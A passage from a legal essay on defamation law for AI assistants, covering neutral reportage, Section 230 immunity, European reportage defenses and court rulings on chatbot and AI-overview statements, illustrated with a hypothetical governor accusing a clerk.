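A 2006 survey of court decisions, which Sosner and Freeman cite, found that seventeen jurisdictions had adopted some version of neutral reportage and thirteen had rejected it. The count is uncertain because courts have confused the doctrine with the fair report privilege, mentioned it only in passing, or split within a single state. In New York, for example, federal courts have accepted it but state courts have rejected it. The U.S. Supreme Court has never ruled on it. Kirtley (2009) recounts that in a 1989 case about "dirty tricks" in an election campaign, Justice Blackmun suggested that the defendant had been "unwise" not to raise it.

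Courts that accept the doctrine have changed its conditions. *Barry* concerned two *Sports Illustrated* articles in which a former college basketball player said that his coach had personally given him improper payments. The player had a criminal conviction and had failed a lie detector test, so it was hard to call him a responsible source. The judge dropped the requirement that the accuser be responsible, reasoning that his reliability did not matter because the magazine was reporting the charge to give the public a full account of a controversy. He asked instead whether both men were parties to an existing dispute and whether the report was accurate and neutral. He counted it in the magazine's favor that it had printed the coach's denials and told readers about the player's guilty plea.

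On this view, a report is more neutral if it includes reasons to distrust the accuser. This helps an assistant, since adding a note on the status of the inquiry would strengthen its protection rather than weaken it. McCraw goes further and proposes judging a report by what readers could reasonably believe about the people in it after reading it. Courts would then focus less on what the reporter was thinking and more on whether the report damaged anyone's reputation.

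These courts also disagree about anonymous rumors. According to Kirtley, Vermont's highest court suggested that even these might qualify. Rhode Island's indicated, in the case about the developer and the fires, that a rumor of unknown origin would not. Rhode Island's position seems sounder, because if a false accusation is newsworthy for what it reveals about the accuser, a rumor with no known author has little news value.

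Courts that reject neutral reportage rely mainly on two Supreme Court decisions. *St. Amant* treats publishing a statement despite serious doubts about its truth as actual malice, but neutral reportage protects publishers who do this. *Gertz* bases the level of protection on who the plaintiff is, not on how newsworthy the subject is. McCraw responds to the *Gertz* objection that a court can apply neutral reportage without judging newsworthiness, because it need only decide whether the target is a public figure and whether the report is neutral. The conflict with *St. Amant* is harder to resolve. Kaufman cited two earlier cases to support his privilege, but in both the publisher had won because the plaintiff could not prove actual malice.

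### Norton v. Glenn: a councilman outside the chamber

The strict view had an uncomfortable result in Pennsylvania. In 1995 William Glenn, a member of the Parkesburg borough council, told a reporter outside the council chamber that the council president and the mayor were homosexuals. He also strongly implied in a written statement that they were child molesters. The *Daily Local News* reported this under the headline "Slurs, insults drag town into controversy," along with the council president's reply that Glenn needed help. The council president and the mayor sued Glenn and the newspaper.

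A jury found that Glenn had defamed them and awarded each man $17,500. Following the trial judge's instructions on neutral reportage, the jury cleared the newspaper because it had accurately conveyed the gist of Glenn's remarks and had not endorsed them. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes the publisher as saying that the public should learn as much as possible about officials "and what they have to say about one another."

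The newspaper lost that victory when the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided *Norton v. Glenn* (2004). The justices called it a "radical notion" that the press could escape liability even when an official proved actual malice, and they predicted that the U.S. Supreme Court would not accept it. They also noted that Pennsylvania's constitution protects reputation alongside life, liberty and property. The two men Glenn had accused were entitled to a new trial, where they could present evidence of what the newspaper's staff had believed. The newspaper asked the U.S. Supreme Court for review, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *stuck neutral*, but the case settled before any retrial. By then voters had removed Glenn from office and kept the other two men, Sosner and Freeman report.

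Justice Ronald Castille agreed that the precedents required this result but thought the newspaper deserved protection. He wrote that a newspaper has a different purpose from the official it quotes, and that such talk from an elected councilman bears on his fitness for office. Castille also worried that newspapers without a privilege would "sanitize" their reports, which would mislead readers about how serious or reckless the accusations were. A cautious assistant could mislead people in the same way. If it tells a Parkesburg voter only that Glenn "made offensive remarks about colleagues", the voter can't tell whether he was rude or accused two people of a terrible crime.

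### Khawar v. Globe: accusations against private people

In June 1968 Khalid Khawar, a young photojournalist, stood near Senator Robert F. Kennedy on a hotel podium shortly before someone else shot Kennedy in another room. The police and the FBI questioned Khawar but never suspected him. Twenty years later a book claimed that a man in photographs from that evening was the real assassin, but it gave him a name other than Khawar's. The book had sold 500 copies when the tabloid *Globe* summarized its claims uncritically in an issue of more than 2.7 million copies. *Globe* also enlarged a photograph and added an arrow pointing at Khawar.

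Khawar, by then a farmer in California, received death threats, and so did his children. He won $1,175,000. The trial judge found that a reader could identify him from the picture in the tabloid *Globe* but not from the smaller, darker one in the book, so only *Globe* had accused a recognizable man.

The California Supreme Court held that neutral reportage, if it exists, does not cover accusations against private people. Kirtley summarizes this as an explicit rejection of the doctrine, but the justices expressly left open whether it covers public figures. The Digital Media Law Project sees a trend toward protecting reports about private people but cites no decision showing it, whereas the California justices found that almost all the courts that accept the doctrine limit it to public officials and public figures.

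Some scholars want to extend the doctrine to cases in which a public figure attacks a private person, such as the governor's attack on a junior clerk, because voters still learn something about the attacker. The justices replied that these accusations seldom help the public resolve a controversy and can devastate someone who has little access to the media. Suing may not help either, because the accuser may have no money. An assistant can often serve both voters and the clerk by leaving out the clerk's name and saying only that the governor accused a junior employee of taking bribes.

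### Why the defense failed for Fox News

After the 2020 presidential election, hosts and guests on Fox News falsely alleged that Dominion Voting Systems had rigged the vote against President Trump. When Dominion sued, Fox consistently argued that it was covering newsworthy allegations by the president's representatives, according to the Media Law Resource Center's *Dominion v Fox* (2023). Its lawyers said that without a neutral reportage defense, a network could be liable for reporting a governor's claim that the women accusing him were liars if some of its editors believed the women.

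Judge Eric Davis of the Delaware Superior Court rejected the neutral reportage defense in March 2023. New York law governed the case, and he considered himself bound by *Hogan v. Herald Co.* (1982), in which New York's courts refused to recognize the defense. He also thought that the doctrine "does not intellectually coexist" with the actual malice standard, which already protects the press when it reports in good faith.

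Davis also ruled that Fox would have lost even if the doctrine applied, because it had not revealed extensive evidence against the allegations. According to an earlier Delaware Superior Court ruling, from December 2021, Dominion alleged that it had sent Fox's executives and anchors emails headed "Setting the Record Straight," with analysis from election experts. Dominion said Fox kept broadcasting the allegations without reporting the emails or using them to correct its guests. It also alleged that Fox's staff suggested answers to guests and endorsed what they said. Fox replied that it had no duty to defend Dominion. Davis accepted that this may ordinarily be true, but said a broadcaster that claims to be neutral must still report the allegations accurately and dispassionately.

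The Delaware Superior Court's *US Dominion, Inc. v. Fox News Network, LLC* (2023) also lists Dominion's evidence that people at Fox did not believe the allegations. The host Sean Hannity testified, "I did not believe it for one second," and the network's research department had found many of the allegations untrue. Judge Davis left actual malice for a jury to decide, but Fox settled for $787.5 million just before the trial opened. Bloomberg Law's *Newsmax Defamed Dominion in 2020 Election Coverage, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that Davis later ruled that Newsmax had defamed Dominion with similar claims.

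As the evidence against Fox shows, the actual malice test makes little distinction between doubts that a broadcaster keeps from its viewers and doubts that a reporter prints next to the accusation. The two cases differ under neutral reportage, because a report that hides strong contrary evidence is not disinterested. An assistant that finds the inquiry's report in a search but leaves it out of the answer is acting more like Fox than Devlin.

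### England, Canada and the European Court of Human Rights

English judges also start from the rule that repeating a libel is as bad as making it, but they have accepted an exception more readily. In *Al-Fagih v HH Saudi Research & Marketing* (2001), a newspaper had reported accusations that members of a divided Saudi dissident movement made against each other. One member sued, and the trial judge faulted the newspaper for not checking what his rival had said about him. A majority of the Court of Appeal still protected the report, because the public had an interest in the quarrel itself and the newspaper had attributed the accusations without adopting them.

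In *Roberts v Gable* (2007), the Court of Appeal considered how neutral a reporter must be. The anti-fascist magazine *Searchlight* had reported a feud in the far-right British National Party, in which one faction accused members of another of stealing money and making threats. Although the magazine was openly hostile to the party, the court protected the article because its main point was that the accusations had been made, not that they were true.

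In *Flood v Times Newspapers* (2012), the UK Supreme Court explained the limits of the reportage defense. *The Times* had reported that police were investigating whether a London detective had taken bribes. The justices protected the article under the broader defense for responsible journalism. Reportage applies when the public interest lies in the fact that someone made an allegation, whereas readers of this article would care whether the detective was corrupt. The journalists therefore needed reasonable grounds for taking the allegation seriously, which they had. The investigation later found no evidence against the detective, and the trial judge ruled that *The Times* lost its protection for the online version once it learned of this and left the article unchanged.

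Section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 replaced the earlier judge-made defense in England and Wales. To use it, a publisher must show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that the publisher reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. Under section 4(3), a court must ignore a failure to verify an allegation if the statement was part of an "accurate and impartial account of a dispute" to which the claimant was a party. If the clerk publicly denies the governor's charge, the clerk is probably a party to a dispute. This is less clear if the clerk has never responded or doesn't know about the interview.

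Canada's Supreme Court gave the most usable instructions in *Grant v. Torstar* (2009). The *Toronto Star* had quoted a resident's suspicion that a businessman had used political influence to win approval for a golf course. The court created a defense of responsible communication that covers reportage. A report of a statement qualifies if the public interest lies in someone having made the statement, and if the report attributes it, preferably to a named person, indicates that it is unverified, sets out both sides fairly, and gives the context. The two-sentence answer about the governor meets most of these conditions, but it would need to add the clerk's denial. The Canadian defense is also open to anyone who publishes on a matter of public interest, including bloggers. In the United States, the Digital Media Law Project warns that some states may not apply neutral reportage to non-traditional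 publishers.

In *Thoma v. Luxembourg* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights rejected a general duty for journalists to distance themselves from damaging statements they quote, because such a duty would obstruct the press. A radio presenter had read from a newspaper article that alleged widespread corruption among forestry officials. Sixty-three officials sued, and Luxembourg's courts held him liable for failing to distance himself from the passage. The European Court found that this violated his freedom of expression, noting that he had made clear he was quoting and had called the article strongly worded.

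An assistant therefore gains little from adding "this does not reflect my views" to every quotation, because the user learns nothing about the clerk from it. Adding "a state inquiry has since found no evidence" gives the user important information.

### Objections to protecting neutral reports

One objection is that the doctrine favors the powerful. Under *Edwards*, newspapers can safely repeat a governor's accusations against a clerk, but they risk liability for repeating a neighbor's accusations against the governor. Supporters of limiting protection to prominent, responsible speakers reply that such speakers are more likely to be right, and that the public has more reason to hear them even when they are wrong. The claim about accuracy fits badly with the rest of the doctrine, which protects reports whether or not the charge is true. The Audubon Society was a respected organization, and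 Kaufman still called its charge "completely foundationless."

In *Start Spreading the News*, Buell (2000) also wants to protect reports of what disreputable sources say. His main example is Juanita Broaddrick's allegation that Bill Clinton had raped her many years before. She had earlier denied it under oath, Clinton denied it through a lawyer, and no court has tested it. In December 1998, Republican leaders urged members of Congress to read sealed documents containing the allegation before voting on impeachment. A senator said that the allegation had apparently influenced some votes. NBC held back an interview with Broaddrick for weeks, while the website of the gossip writer Matt Drudge spread the outline of her story to millions of people.

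Buell argues that under *Edwards*, a newspaper could have safely repeated NBC's interview but not Drudge's account of it. He thinks this distinction made sense only when disreputable publishers had small audiences. When officials are acting on an allegation that voters don't know about, voters should learn what is influencing those officials, and open coverage may also prompt reporters to find out whether the allegation is true.

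Buell's example is persuasive because members of Congress were about to vote. His more general claim, that a story's importance now depends on the size of its audience, is too broad. It would let anyone with enough followers make a rumor safe to repeat, and a few people with many accounts can make a rumor look widespread. An assistant should look for evidence that an allegation has influenced public affairs before treating its popularity as a reason to relay it.

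Critics also worry that the doctrine lets people use the press to spread smears. A politician who can't get a newspaper to endorse a lie can announce it and let the newspaper report the announcement. In principle the target can still sue the politician, as Glenn's targets did successfully, but that can fail. In *Edwards*, the jury cleared Arbib and the appeals court cleared Clement and the *Times*, so three scientists whom the *Times* had named in connection with a baseless charge of corruption received nothing.

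The requirement that reports be disinterested is the best protection against laundering, if courts enforce it. Three years after *Edwards*, in *Cianci v. New Times Publishing Co.*, the Second Circuit refused to protect a magazine that had revived an old accusation against a mayor without giving his side. A politician who smears someone gains less from a report that puts the denial and the evidence next to the accusation, but still gains something if readers remember the accusation and forget the rest.

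The actual malice test discourages checking more than neutral reportage does, because what a reporter finds can be used to prove that they doubted the accusation. Neutral reportage removes that risk, though it may give reporters little reason to find out whether the accusation is true. They must still verify that the accuser made it, and no version of the doctrine protects a fabricated attribution.

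### Whether an assistant can be a neutral reporter

Courts have mostly judged whether a report is "disinterested" by its content. Motives would be hard to assess in an assistant. Kaufman protected Devlin regardless of his private views, and *Searchlight* won although it campaigned against the people it wrote about. A judge could likewise check whether an assistant's answer endorses the governor's charge, exaggerates it or leaves out the clerk's side, and an assistant can pass that test. Its developer might still have a stake in some answers, such as when the accused person is a competitor's chief executive, and a court would have good reason to read those more closely.

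Users can also push an answer away from neutrality, much as Fox's hosts, according to Dominion, shaped what their guests said. If a user writes, "Explain how the governor caught the crooked clerk," an assistant can stay neutral only by restating the request as a question about what the governor alleged.

Answering one person's question is less obviously reporting. Devlin wrote a single article for the public about an existing controversy, whereas an assistant picks claims out of a lot of material to suit one user, and no editor decides that the result is news. This difference seems unimportant when the user asks what the governor said about the clerk, because the accusation is the subject of the question and a voter has the same interest in an accurate answer whether it reaches one person or a million.

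The difference matters more when a landlord asks the assistant whether the clerk would make a good tenant. The landlord isn't interested in the governor, so if the assistant mentions the accusation, it is offering it as evidence about the clerk. The reasoning in *Flood* suggests that reportage would then no longer apply. The assistant would need grounds for thinking the accusation might be true, and the inquiry suggests it is false.

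A request to list everything anyone has ever accused the clerk of is even further from *Edwards*. McCraw notes that some courts have refused the privilege for accusations that came out of a reporter's own investigation, apparently because no controversy existed until the reporter started asking. That distinction is not clear-cut, since Devlin had to coax the names out of Arbib. But an assistant that gathers scattered complaints from old forum posts and court filings produces a collection of charges that no one accuser made, which leaves the clerk with no single accuser to answer, even though each item may be accurate and correctly attributed.

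## Whether an AI answer is the company's own statement

The protections for official records and neutral reports matter only to someone whom the law treats as publishing an accusation. In the United States, an AI company may try to avoid that status by relying on Section 230, a 1996 federal statute. Its central sentence, reprinted in the magazine Reason, provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." If the governor posts on a social network that the clerk took bribes, the clerk can sue the governor but not the network. A newspaper that printed the same post on its letters page would not have this protection.

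The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* quotes the statute's definition of an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part," one statement can have several providers. An AI company that helped develop the accusation against the clerk can't escape a lawsuit by pointing out that the governor made it first.

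### The material contribution test

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained when a website that helps its users create content loses its immunity in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had rooms with people who needed them. It required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide which listings people saw. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination. The judges denied the website immunity for its compulsory questions and for the profiles and searches built on them, but upheld it for a comments box where subscribers could write whatever they liked. They reasoned that a service helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality."

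In the opinion's defamation example, a website operator who corrects the spelling of a user's message or trims it for length keeps immunity. An operator who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses it, because the edit turns an innocent message into a libel. The test therefore depends on who supplied the part that makes the statement unlawful, even if someone else wrote most of the words.

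### Own speech or search result

Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, thinks the law doesn't protect the company behind a chatbot, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI* quotes him as saying that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes "beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content." *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* predicted that courts would expressly deny immunity to AI systems that materially contribute to content.

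Eugene Volokh rejects the possible defense that a company's model only recombines what other people wrote. He argues that people also build their sentences from words and patterns they have come across, and this doesn't excuse a person who assembles a libel. Baughman (2026) relies on this argument in *Defamation by chatbot*. She represents an activist who is suing Google over chatbot statements, so she has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is sound because almost no sentence would have an author if recombining words were enough for immunity.

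Defenders of immunity compare an assistant to a search engine. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) likens a neutral service to a pipe, whose owner isn't responsible for the water's quality. Courts have applied that idea even to software that recommends content. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), for example, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 covered algorithms that suggested Hamas content to users.

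The statute's wording also supports this side. Its definition of an online service includes providers of software tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content," and a summary is a digest in the ordinary sense. Gorsuch's remark echoes that phrase, so it is better evidence about AI poems than about AI summaries. Still, the definition only establishes which companies can invoke Section 230. A company that makes a digesting tool must also show that someone else provided the information at issue, which will be true of only some AI answers.

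### Court decisions on Section 230 and generative AI

As of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI, according to Baughman. This is partly because judges have rarely had to decide the question. Quinn Emanuel's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) finds that the first suits over chatbots have mostly turned on product liability, negligence and ordinary defamation law. Adams's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) reports that Google did not cite Section 230 among its three grounds for dismissing a suit over accusations its AI had allegedly made up. That omission doesn't mean a court has rejected the defense, but it suggests that Google's lawyers didn't expect much from it.

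The closest ruling came in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about advertising. Investors who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks said that scammers had lured them with ads on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta's AI advertising tool had generated some of the text and images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal district court in Northern California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' inspiration, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta." On the same day he dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads.

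The law professor Eric Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies word for word from its index or from a user, but not text the model newly creates. The ruling only weakly supports so broad a rule, because Seeborg was deciding only whether the investors' allegations, if true, would defeat immunity. In June he dismissed *Bouck* anyway, because a federal securities statute barred the investors' state-law claims, so no court will determine in that case what the tool actually wrote. Another judge in the same district followed him in July in two related cases.

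The data broker LiveRamp compiled other people's information into dossiers on individuals and sold them. A court treated it as a content provider because it was at least partly responsible for creating the dossiers. Goldman, who reports the ruling in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), is unhappy with the court's reasoning that a company loses immunity by "shaping" content. The objection is justified, because even an editor who only fixes spelling shapes content.

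Selecting content may create a separate legal risk. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court denied TikTok immunity after its algorithm recommended a video of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" to a child. A New York appeals court rejected that approach in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) and treated recommendations as protected editorial decisions. *Anderson* also poses less risk to an assistant than it appears to, because the judges suggested that TikTok's position might have been better if the child had searched for the video, and a user who asks what the governor said about the clerk is searching.

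Even a company with a good Section 230 defense may now have to wait longer for it to succeed. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit treated the statute as a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). A company that loses on Section 230 early in a case therefore can't appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that this will mean long and costly lawsuits. AI companies therefore have more reason to word answers carefully, since a Section 230 defense may succeed too late to save them much money.

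### Four answers about the clerk

Suppose a broadcaster posts a transcript of the governor's interview, and an assistant retrieves it. The assistant might write any of these sentences:

- **Quotation:** The governor said, "The clerk took bribes."
- **Close paraphrase:** The governor accused the clerk of accepting kickbacks.
- **Synthesis:** The clerk approved road permits in return for bribes.
- **Invention:** A grand jury indicted the clerk.

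Immunity is most plausible for the quotation. The governor supplied the accusation and the broadcaster put it online, while the assistant added only a true statement about who was speaking. Search engines do much the same when they display an excerpt under a link. But the quotation must be exact, and cutting it must not change its meaning. If the governor said, "I can't tell you that the clerk took bribes," and the assistant quotes only the last four words, it has created an accusation the governor didn't make, as the operator did by deleting "not." A model that quotes from memory instead of retrieving the transcript may also get the words wrong, and any accusation the error adds is the company's own.

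It is unclear whether Section 230 protects the paraphrase. *Roommates.com* supports immunity, because "kickbacks" is no worse than "bribes" and the defamatory part still comes from the governor. Goldman's reading of *Bouck* weighs against immunity, because the sentence is new. Crowell & Moring consider it an open question whether Section 230 covers AI tools that summarize content, and warn that even a summary of user reviews might count as new content.

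Whether a synthesis is the company's own statement should depend on where the accusation came from. Suppose the governor spoke of bribes without saying what they were for, and a news story reported that the clerk had approved permits for a road contractor. Neither source claims that the clerk approved the permits in exchange for bribes, so the assistant supplied that claim. If both sources had made that exact charge, the synthesis would differ little from a paraphrase. The LiveRamp ruling doesn't settle this, because the plaintiffs there objected to the dossiers themselves, while a defamation plaintiff objects to a false meaning.

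Immunity is least plausible when the model invents the claim. The Institute for Security and Technology asks who provides a fabricated claim, since the user didn't write it and the developer didn't choose the words. Authorship is a real puzzle here, but Section 230 requires *another* provider, and a claim the model invented doesn't have one. The company's position improves only if the user supplied the falsehood, for example by asking the assistant to polish a paragraph that already says a grand jury indicted the clerk. Even then, *Bouck* suggests that the company would be responsible for any false details the assistant added.

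### Whether quoting is safer than correcting

If Goldman's reading is right, a company whose assistant gives a better answer would have a weaker defense. For example, one assistant might only quote the governor's accusation, while another writes, "The governor accused the clerk of taking bribes, but a state inquiry found no evidence." The second answer is better for both the user and the clerk, but only the first consists mainly of text that someone else provided.

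The decisions don't require that result. The investors in *Bouck* alleged that Meta's tool wrote some of the false statements that deceived them. The second assistant added a true attribution and a true finding in the clerk's favor, and neither contributes to what makes the governor's accusation unlawful. Under *Roommates.com*, both answers should be immune from liability for it.

The history of Section 230 also counts against punishing corrections. Congress passed it partly in response to a 1995 New York decision that exposed the online service Prodigy to liability for a user's libel because Prodigy screened its message boards. Lawmakers wanted to let services clean up harmful content without becoming responsible for all of it. Denying immunity to an assistant because it corrected an accusation would bring back a similar penalty.

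An assistant can avoid most of the problem by quoting the accusation exactly and putting the status note in a separate sentence. The accusation is then still the governor's information, even on Goldman's reading. The note is the company's own statement, but a true statement that an inquiry found no evidence doesn't defame the clerk. At worst, then, the case law gives companies a reason to quote rather than paraphrase, but no good reason to leave out the correction.

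That preference has drawbacks. An exact quotation repeats the accusation in the governor's own words, which may be more vivid and damaging than a sober paraphrase. It also works badly for a user who wants a forty-minute speech summarized in two sentences.

Uncertainty about immunity may discourage corrections more than any ruling does. Crowell & Moring advise companies that want immunity to avoid "prompt design, rewrites, and defaults steering outputs based on their content." An instruction to add a status note to every serious accusation is such a default, so a company that followed the advice literally would remove it. If the company kept the note and immunity failed for some other reason, the note could also count as evidence that the company doubted the accusation. The advice makes sense for a platform that hosts posts, but it is poor guidance for an assistant, which writes most of its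 output and would not become a mere carrier of other people's words by writing carelessly.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could change the rules directly. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting, Fortune (2025) reported. In December 2025, Senator Lindsey Graham and nine colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal the statute altogether. The repeal would take effect two years after enactment, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025). In June 2026, Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3546* listed no action after the bill's referral to a committee on the day it was introduced.

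A House Democrat has also proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Full repeal would have the clearest effect on how assistants relay accusations. It would end the legal advantage of copying, because an assistant that quoted the governor would be subject to the republication rule, as a newspaper is.

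### Munich: Google's AI overviews

Germany has no equivalent of Section 230, but its courts draw a similar distinction. A search engine that merely helps people find other websites is liable only in narrow circumstances. One that makes those websites' content its own is directly liable, and a court can order it to stop without finding it at fault.

The first major test for AI summaries came from a Munich publishing house that runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). On January 20 and 26, 2026, searches for this combination produced AI overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. In one, the answer was that yes, the business was known for dubious practices, and in the other, that yes, there were signs of scams. Together, the overviews included claims that the business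 lured customers into subscriptions they hadn't knowingly agreed to, billed people after phone calls that never took place, kept changing its name to avoid being traced, and ignored letters.

The first source Google listed was a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning didn't mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the two businesses.

The publisher's lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied that it could not handle complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced a similar overview, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The publisher and a subsidiary sought an injunction. After a hearing in April, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's regional courts, granted most of it on May 28, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

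The judges had four main reasons for treating the overviews as Google's own statements:

- The overviews used their own words and structure. They opened with a "yes," sorted the alleged misconduct under headings and advised readers what to do.
- They contained claims that no linked page made, above all the connection with the other company.
- Google had chosen to offer the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms. It could also compare an overview with the pages behind it, without having to contact their owners.
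- The publisher could not sue the linked websites over statements they had never made. If Google were liable only for obvious violations, nobody would be liable for the rest.

Germany's highest civil court had earlier ruled that search engines had to act only after learning of an obvious violation, partly because nobody could use the internet without them. The Munich judges said that people can use the internet without AI overviews. They were willing to consider that Google might have no duty to check an overview until someone complained, but here the publisher had complained twice.

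Google argued that users could see from the links that the information came from elsewhere, and that they knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have checked it. They compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without opening the paper. The overview made complete sense by itself and contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the overview would be much less useful than Google said. A Georgia court gave far more weight to ChatGPT's warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI*, according to Quinn Emanuel.

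A link had helped BuzzFeed in its American case over the Steele dossier because it led readers to an account of the official proceeding, whereas Google's link led to an article about someone else. Citing sources does little to help an assistant unless they support the sentences they are attached to.

The judges also rejected Google's claim to the protection for hosts under the EU's Digital Services Act, because Google had done more than store other people's content. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, describes the case as involving an ordinary falsehood but an unusual theory of liability.

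The passage on customer reviews matters most for relayed claims. Google cited complaints on review sites to support some of the statements, such as the one that the shop was hard to reach. The judges said that anonymous reviews did not prove these statements, and that Google had adopted them by putting them in words the reviewers had not used. That reasoning comes close to treating every paraphrase as adoption, but the overview had presented the complaints as facts. If it had said, "Some reviewers complain that the shop ignores letters," the judges would have had to decide whether rewording a claim adopts it even when the answer says whose claim it is.

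Google won on two points. The publisher hadn't disproved the claim that it worked with a particular debt collector, and the judges didn't think the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it. They also refused to ban a statement that appeared in neither overview and was at most a conclusion readers might draw. By the time of the ruling, Google's overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, but the judges still granted the injunction because Google had made no binding promise and its algorithms might produce the old text again.

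The injunction is preliminary and awards no damages. Google disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital.

### Hamburg and Frankfurt

A Hamburg court had already held an AI company responsible for a chatbot's statement, on a simpler ground. In August 2025, a user on the social network X received a reply from the account of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, listing German organizations that supposedly depended on state money. According to the reply, Campact, a campaigning group, got a large share of its funds from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

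Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) ordered xAI on September 23 to stop spreading the claim. Because the claim harmed Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true, but the company offered no evidence. The court held that xAI had adopted the claim by presenting it on its own account, even though an AI had written the post. The judges thought users would give Grok's statements particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts.

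This reasoning could cover more cases than the Munich court's. The Munich judges relied heavily on what Google's AI had added to its sources, so an exact quotation might not have counted as Google's own statement. If presenting a statement on the company's account is enough to make it the company's own, even a word-for-word copy of a source may count. But the Hamburg order is three pages long, xAI barely contested the facts, and the judges did not consider a post that credited an accusation to someone else.

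Google won a case in Frankfurt that month, but that case involved competition law instead. A group of doctors objected to an AI overview about penis enlargement surgery, arguing in effect that a dominant search engine was obstructing them with false medical information. The Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed their application on September 10, 2025, because the overview was "ultimately not false" when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. The judges accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, and heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* concludes that companies may be able to use competition law against AI errors.

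The Frankfurt and Munich rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Frankfurt court let one part of an overview clarify another, while the Munich court refused to let Google rely on pages that users would have had to open themselves. An assistant that reports the governor's accusation should state the inquiry's finding in the answer itself, because a German court might ignore a finding that the user could reach only by following a link.

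## What courts have decided in suits over chatbot statements

In the United States, people who say that an AI system defamed them have mostly sued over accusations that originated with the system. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (June 2026) counted nine American suits over AI output. One, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ended in a judgment based on evidence. Most of the rest have settled, gone to arbitration or not moved past the opening stages.

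### Walters v. OpenAI: an invention its only reader didn't believe

On May 4, 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a federal lawsuit in Washington State that he was covering, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed the suit. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that ChatGPT first warned Riehl that it could not access the internet. The ABA Journal reported that Riehl kept asking for a summary and ChatGPT told him the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. As Lambert points out in *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters was not a party to the suit and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

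Riehl was unusually hard to mislead. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokespeople. Goldman adds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and that the foundation had filed its suit after the cutoff date of the version he was using. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 without giving a detailed explanation. On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she granted summary judgment to OpenAI, meaning she found no factual dispute that required a trial. She gave three reasons. Tedone (2026) stresses in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* that they were independent, so any one of them would have defeated Walters's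 claim.

Her first reason rested on Georgia's test of whether someone could reasonably understand a statement as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff." Cason applied the test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses." She wrote that such a reader would have checked the accusation before believing it. She added that because Riehl did not actually believe it, the output had no defamatory meaning.

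This is the least convincing part of the decision because it makes the answer's legal meaning depend on who asked. If one of Walters's listeners had asked ChatGPT the same question for the first time and believed the reply, the same words might have been defamatory. Goldman therefore concludes only that a user's familiarity with AI errors may make a court less likely to find an answer defamatory.

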